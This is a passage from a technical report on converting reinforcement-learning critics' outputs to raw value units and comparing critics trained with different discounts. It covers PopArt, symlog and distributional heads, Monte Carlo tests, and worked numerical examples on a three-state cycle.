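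The choice of metric can also affect which probe looks best. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from a language model's hidden states. Its linear probe had a mean absolute error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834 with the target. A small neural network had a lower error (0.117) but also a lower correlation (0.801). PopArt's scaling would change the errors but not the correlations, and a nonlinear transform could change both.

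Probes are even harder to compare across discounts. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) fitted linear decoders for value in a grid world to a transformer's activations, and test error was lowest at γ = 0.4. At that discount, a state three steps from a reward of 1 is worth only 0.064, compared with 0.51 at γ = 0.8, so a decoder can predict values near zero for most distant states and still have a small error. The study also notes that a linear decoder could predict value fairly well from the agent's coordinates alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) includes two controls that help in such cases, fitting the same kind of probe to the network's raw input and to random targets. If a probe on the input predicts value as well as one on the hidden layer, the hidden-layer probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computed the value.

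## Putting critics into common units

To compare two critics, a researcher must convert their values to raw units and then account for any difference between their discounts. Good records and a test against actual returns are usually enough to recover the raw units. A difference in discounts is harder to correct, because a value alone doesn't contain the information needed to convert it from one discount to another.

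### From a saved critic to raw units

The steps go in this order because an early mistake can later look like a fault in the critic.

1. Record how training defined reward and time. This includes any clipping, scaling, shift or bonus, the number of frames per action, the events that ended an episode, and γ.
2. Identify the type of head and find its exact readout in the version of the code that trained it.
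3. Load the weights together with all running statistics from the same training step.
4. Invert the transforms, starting with the one that training applied last.
5. Undo any constant scaling or shift of the rewards.
6. Check whether values have run into the ends of the support.
7. Compare the results with actual returns under the critic's own policy and discount.

*Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2020), a study of predicting Atari rewards at many discounts, includes a table of settings that is a good model for step 1. The table lists the frame skip (each action lasts four frames), the chance that the game repeats the previous action (25 percent), whether losing a life ends the episode (no), and the time limit (27,000 steps). A full record should also include reward clipping, which the table omits.

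Frame skip matters because γ applies once per action. With a frame skip of 4, a γ of 0.99 is equivalent to about 0.9975 per frame, which gives an effective horizon of 400 frames. An agent that acts on every frame with the same γ has an effective horizon of 100 frames. In a game that gives 1 point per frame, the first agent's critic would correctly output about 400 and the second's about 100. Episode endings can cause similar confusion. If training treated each lost life as the end, the critic predicts points only until the next lost life, so its predictions will look too low in a test that continues to the end of the game.

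Bonuses, such as SAC's bonus for random actions, are easy to forget because they may appear only in the critic's target. A bonus of 0.1 per step adds about 10 to a long-run value at γ = 0.99, so a test that adds up only the environment's rewards would show an error of about 10 even for a perfect critic.

Clipping is the only preprocessing that no later step can undo, because it changes the agent's objective, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. The critic may predict clipped returns perfectly, so it is fairer to test its predictions against clipped returns. Running the agent and adding up the true rewards gives its policy's value in points, but this is a new measurement rather than a value recovered from the critic.

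Step 3 matters most for PopArt, whose statistics, as Hessel and colleagues found, rose and fell with the agent's score.

A mistake in step 4 can be hard to spot. Suppose an agent divides its rewards by 1.1 and then applies symlog to the targets. A raw value of 110 becomes 100 after the division and 4.615 after symlog. Applying symexp and then multiplying by 1.1 returns 110, but multiplying first gives 159, which is also a plausible value.

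The table shows these steps for each scheme, where x is the head's output. The last column refers to a plot of actual returns against recovered values.

| Scheme | What to load | Conversion to raw units | What is lost | Check that exposes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | clipping rule | none | sizes of rewards | comparison with clipped returns |
| Rewards divided by S | S | Sx | nothing, if S had settled | slope other than 1 |
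| Reward centering | average-reward estimate R̄ and γ | x + R̄/(1−γ) | nothing, if R̄ had settled | intercept other than 0 |
| PopArt | μ and σ for the right task | σx + μ | nothing | slope or intercept |
| h, single output | ε | h⁻¹(x) | true mean of noisy returns | round trip, then a curved plot |
| Symlog, single output | nothing more | symexp(x) | true mean of noisy returns | curved plot |
| MuZero on Atari | bins and ε | average, then h⁻¹ | true mean of noisy returns; values beyond ±58,700 | states before random rewards |
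| DreamerV3, 2023 | bins | average, then symexp | true mean of noisy returns | states before random rewards |
| DreamerV3, 2024 onwards | bins | average of raw bins | values beyond ±485 million | probability split between two distant bins |
| C51, two-hot or HL-Gauss on raw returns | ends of the support, number of bins | average of bins | returns outside the support | points piled up at one value |
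| Quantile head | number of outputs and κ | average of outputs | some rare outcomes | states with skewed returns |

### Testing against actual returns

A Monte Carlo return is the discounted sum of the rewards an agent collects after a given state. The average return over many runs from that state estimates the state's value without using the critic. To test their predictions on the game Centipede, Sherstan and colleagues saved 269 states of the game, played 1,000 episodes to the end from each one, and averaged the returns.

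The number of runs needed depends on how much the returns vary. If a return is 0 or 1000 with equal chance, the standard error of the average is about 31 after 256 runs and 16 after 1,000. The runs also have to be long enough, because stopping after n steps in an endless task with steady rewards leaves out a fraction γⁿ of the value. Reducing this to 1 percent takes about 460 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Even 1 percent can be as large as the differences in value between states, as in the three-state cycle at γ = 0.99.

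The runs must follow the policy whose value the critic estimates. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) repeats the test at intervals during training, using the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Random exploratory actions would usually lower the returns, making an accurate critic of the greedy policy look too optimistic.

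The results are easiest to read with the recovered value on the horizontal axis and the actual return on the vertical axis. An accurate critic then gives a line with slope 1 through the origin, even with only one run per state, because noise in the returns averages out. If the axes are swapped, an accurate critic may not give a slope of 1. Suppose every return is either 0 or 1000, the chance of 1000 is 25 percent in half the states and 75 percent in the other half, and the critic correctly outputs 250 and 750. Fitting single returns to the critic's values gives a slope of 1, but fitting the critic's values to single returns gives a slope of 0.25.

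Summary scores can hide mistakes that the plot would show. Sherstan and colleagues found that a network could have the lowest squared error while always outputting the same number, so they also required its predictions to correlate with the actual returns. Explained variance, a common score for critics, is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the target variance. An error that is constant across states has no variance, so a PopArt critic with the wrong μ can still score a perfect 1.

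The choice of target can also inflate explained variance. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a PPO critic whose explained variance quickly approached 1 when its targets bootstrapped from its own earlier predictions (λ = 0.99). The critic had learned to predict those targets, but not necessarily the final rewards. Computing explained variance against complete returns avoids this problem.

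### Slope, intercept and curvature

If every reward was ten times smaller in training than in the test, the plot is a line through the origin with slope 10. Loading the wrong PopArt statistics also gives a straight line. In the cycle at γ = 0.99, loading the outdated μ of 63 from the earlier example gives slope 1 and intercept 37. Loading twice the correct σ gives slope 0.5 and intercept 50, and the line crosses the diagonal at 100. Adding a constant to every reward during training also shifts the line in endless tasks, but it scatters the points in episodic tasks.

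A curve usually means a missing or incorrect inverse. For example, decoding h with an ε of 0.01 instead of 0.001 turns 1000 into 671 and 100 into 85, so the plot bends upwards. If the critic has the noise bias of h or symlog, states with deterministic outcomes lie on the diagonal, but states before a random reward lie off it. Their recovered values are too low when the rewards are positive. Saturation puts many states with different returns at the same horizontal position, usually near the end of the support.

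Testing a critic with the wrong discount can produce the same patterns as several of these errors. Testing the cycle's γ = 0.99 critic against returns discounted at 0.9 gives a fitted line with a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −95, much as a shift in the rewards would. In a task whose only reward is a single 1, the same mistake produces a curved relationship between the critic's values and the returns.

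The critic may also be wrong. DQN's targets use the highest of several estimates, which is often one that is too high by chance. If 18 actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.89 on average. If this happened at every step, bootstrapping at γ = 0.99 would compound it into a bias of almost 90. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compares critics' average values with the actual discounted returns of their final policies on six Atari games. DQN's values were consistently too high, in some games vastly so, while Double DQN's were much closer to the returns. (The paper's formula for the average value has "argmax" where it should have "max".) *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that some overestimation persists in Double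 DQN and that training two separate value functions reduces it further.

Errors can change the order of states or actions only if they are uneven, so *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2021) reports the spread of the errors as well as their average. It divides both by the size of the average return, which makes results comparable as the agent improves but not across discount factors, because the average return includes the offset.

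A critic can also have the wrong slope even when its units are correct. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained language models on mathematics problems and estimated the true chance of success at points within each answer by sampling many continuations. The chance often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's value stayed nearly flat. The actual return then changes more than the predicted value, which can give a slope above 1, just as undoing too little scaling would.

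Li and colleagues explain part of this flattening with an identity. Every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of vₜ within the answer

Here vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction for that answer. For a correct answer with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would remove the 0.06. But over many continuations from each position, squared error is still lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success, so the identity explains flattening only together with limited data or an imperfectly trained network. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions produce very similar updates. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer reduced its squared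 error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through.

The same work suggests a way to tell flattening from a wrong scale. The critics captured the differences between answers but not the changes within them. A missing scale factor would change both by the same factor, so fitting one slope between answers and another within them should show which problem is present.

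The error can also depend on the value itself. *Start Classifying* reports that the squared-error critic was overconfident about likely failures, which gave it a Brier score of 0.296 where the true chance of success was below one half, compared with 0.121 for the HL-Gauss critic. Measured calibration also depends on the readout. Reading the HL-Gauss head by its most probable bin instead of its average reduced the worst calibration error from 0.302 to 0.162, but the test should use the average because PPO trains on it.

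### Why no formula converts one discount to another

No function can convert every value at γ = 0.9 to the corresponding value at γ = 0.99, because two states can have the same value at the first discount and different values at the second. For example, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards has a value of 0.9 at both discounts. A state that gives a single reward of 1 after one step of delay also has a value of 0.9 at γ = 0.9, but its value at γ = 0.99 is 0.99.

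The same argument works for any two different discounts γ and γ′ with γ > 0. A reward of γ now and a reward of 1 one step later have the same value at γ but different values at γ′. Both states can belong to the same environment, so knowing which environment the critic comes from doesn't help. A C51 or quantile critic doesn't help either, because both returns are deterministic and their distributions at γ = 0.9 are identical.

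A value can be converted from one discount factor γ to another with enough knowledge of when rewards arrive. If the only reward is a 1 received after k steps, the value is γᵏ, so k can be calculated from the value and γ. If the reward is the same at every step forever, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the value by 10. For that change in γ, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.99 in the single-reward task and 9 in the constant-reward task.

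Knowing the values of all states and the probabilities of moving between them is also enough. The expected reward in a state is its value minus γ times the average value of the next state. In the cycle at γ = 0.9, this gives rewards of 3 for A and 0 for B and C, which can be used to calculate the values at any other discount. The conversion magnifies some errors, though. If every value is 0.1 too high at γ = 0.9, every value converted to γ = 0.99 is 1 too high.

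### Multiplying by (1−γ)

Multiplying a value by (1−γ) turns it into a weighted average of future rewards, with weights (1−γ)γᵏ that add up to 1. In the cycle, the value of state A becomes 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and 1.01 at γ = 0.99, both close to the average reward of 1. But the gap between A and B becomes 0.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99, although the raw gaps are nearly equal. The method is therefore suitable for comparing the overall level of value in continuing tasks, but not for comparing differences between states.

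Sherstan and colleagues used this factor for a different purpose, to balance the training of one network across many discounts. Their network, a Gamma-net, takes γ and features of the current state as input and outputs the value at that discount. On each transition, it trains on several discounts, with the usual TD error for each.

To keep long horizons from dominating the shared weights, Sherstan and colleagues start from a scaled value f = (1−γ)V. With one-step targets, where C is the reward and V′ and f′ are values at the next state, its TD error is

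(1−γ)C + γf′ − f = (1−γ)(C + γV′ − V)

Learning f is therefore equivalent to learning V with the error scaled by (1−γ), so the network can keep its output V in raw units. (An appendix mentions networks that divide by (1−γ), so anyone reusing a Gamma-net should check whether its last layer produces V or f.)

Sherstan and colleagues concluded that scaling had no clear universal benefit. On a simple repeating signal, it reduced the error at short horizons and increased it at long ones. On Centipede, it reduced the overall error, with the largest improvement at long horizons, which surprised them. On five more Atari games, with agents trained for longer, scaling generally helped at short horizons and hurt at medium and long ones.

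Gamma-nets predicted well across horizons from 1 to 100 steps, with a small loss of accuracy compared with a separate network for each horizon. On a robot arm, a Gamma-net had lower total error than separate predictors at three of four discounts, but slightly higher error at γ = 0.99 (273 versus 253). On Centipede, interpolating between separate networks was more accurate than the Gamma-net at intermediate horizons.

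### Subtracting the offset

Subtracting the average reward divided by (1−γ) from each value preserves the differences between values, whereas multiplying by (1−γ) shrinks them. The subtraction is valid in continuing tasks where the long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state.

The average reward R̄ has to be accurate, because under Naik and colleagues' formula an error of 0.01 shifts every value by 1 at γ = 0.99. Errors in R̄ matter less when converting a centered critic back to raw units. If the critic trained to convergence with an R̄ that was too low by k, its values are too high by k/(1−γ), and adding R̄/(1−γ) with the same R̄ cancels the error exactly.

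Subtracting the average value over the states that the policy visits gives the same result if the critic is accurate, and also removes any error that is equal in all states. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, define the true differential values as those that average to zero over these states. They note that most earlier average-reward algorithms learn differential values only up to an unknown constant. Centering the values is easy when the data come from the policy itself, but with another policy's data the average is over the wrong mix of states, so they developed a method that learns the correct centering from such data.

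The next table applies multiplication and subtraction to the three tasks from the start of the report. Each cell gives results for γ = 0.99 first, then γ = 0.999.

| What the task pays | Raw value | Multiplied by (1−γ) | Less the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step for ever | 100, 1000 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 per step for 100 steps | 63.4, 95.2 | 0.634, 0.095 | 63.4, 95.2 |
| a single 1, 100 steps away | 0.366, 0.905 | 0.0037, 0.0009 | 0.366, 0.905 |

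Both methods work for the endless task. In the other two tasks, multiplication makes the longer-horizon critic's values much lower than the shorter-horizon critic's, although its raw values are higher. Subtraction changes nothing in these two tasks because the rewards eventually stop, which makes the long-run average reward zero.

### Re-estimating values at a shared discount

The only method that works for all three tasks is to re-estimate both policies' values at the same discount. The simplest way is to run each policy from the same saved states and store the individual rewards. A weighted sum of these rewards then gives the return at any discount, so the runs don't have to be repeated for each γ if they are long enough for the largest one.

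When training runs take a lot of compute, an alternative is to freeze the network's features and train a new value head on them at the shared discount, with data from the same policy. *Gamma-Nets* did something close to this in its Atari experiments, which saved the last internal features of trained agents and fitted new value networks to them, including a separate network for each horizon. A new head can use only what the features contain, and an agent with a short horizon may never have learned to represent distant rewards. The new head's values therefore also need the Monte Carlo test, at least on a sample of states.

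The discount factor can determine which policy looks better. If one policy gets a reward of 0.95 immediately and another gets a reward of 1 after one step, the first is better at γ = 0.9 (0.95 versus 0.90), and the second is better at γ = 0.99 (0.99 versus 0.95).

### A full comparison on the three-state cycle

Suppose two critics evaluate the same policy in the cycle. One uses PopArt with γ = 0.9 and saved statistics μ = 10 and σ = 0.859. The other has a single symlog output and γ = 0.99. Neither agent clipped or scaled its rewards, and both act once per time step. A raw output x converts to a value of 0.859x + 10 for the PopArt critic and e^x − 1 for the symlog critic.

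| | PopArt output | Raw value, γ = 0.9 | Less 10 | Symlog output | Raw value, γ = 0.99 | Less 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.246 | 11.07 | 1.07 | 4.62504 | 101.01 | 1.01 |
| B | −1.203 | 8.97 | −1.03 | 4.60514 | 99.00 | −1.00 |
| C | −0.043 | 9.96 | −0.04 | 4.61509 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| A − B | 2.449 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.01990 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The difference between A and B in the PopArt critic's head outputs is more than 100 times the difference in the other critic's. In raw units the gaps are almost equal, but the second critic's values are about 90 higher in every state. The average reward is 1, so the offsets are 10 and 100. After subtracting them, the two critics' values differ by at most 0.06. This remainder comes from the different discounts, not from a decoding error. For example, A's next reward after the immediate one is three steps away, and the two discounts weight it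 differently.

The symlog outputs need five decimals because the gaps between them are small. Programs often save outputs in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which can store only multiples of 0.03125 near 4.6. A and C would both become 4.625, and no inverse could separate them.

At the end, the Monte Carlo test should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 for each critic against returns computed with that critic's own discount. Evaluating the policy with γ = 0.99 for both critics would give identical values, so the discount accounts for the whole difference between them.

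### When the policies differ too

Agents trained with different discounts usually learn different policies, so their critics' values differ for two reasons. Suppose the second agent in the cycle found a shortcut from B straight back to A, so that it collects the reward of 3 every two steps instead of every three. Its value for A is 3/(1−γ²). Evaluating both policies at both discounts gives four values for state A:

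| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 11.07 | 101.01 |
| With the shortcut | 15.79 | 150.75 |

If the first critic evaluates the original cycle at γ = 0.9 and the second evaluates the shortcut at γ = 0.99, their values for A differ by 139.68. Changing the discount first attributes 89.94 of this difference to the discount and 49.75 to the policy (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Changing the policy first attributes 134.96 to the discount and 4.72 to the policy. Neither split is more correct, so a statement about how much better a policy is has to include the discount.

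Subtracting each policy's own offset would make the better policy look worse here. The shortcut raises the average reward from 1 to 1.5, and at γ = 0.99 its offset is 150. The centered value of A is 0.75 with the shortcut and 1.01 without it. Centered values are useful for comparing states under one policy, but centering removes the offset, which contains most of the advantage of a better policy.

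The same loss can be large in less artificial tasks. In the queueing problem from the reward-centering experiments, Wan, Naik and Sutton report that accepting every customer earns about 2.2 per step, while their learned policies reached about 2.6. At γ = 0.99, the corresponding offsets are 220 and 260. Comparing centered values would discard this difference of 40, but running both policies from the same states and comparing their discounted returns at γ = 0.99 would keep it.
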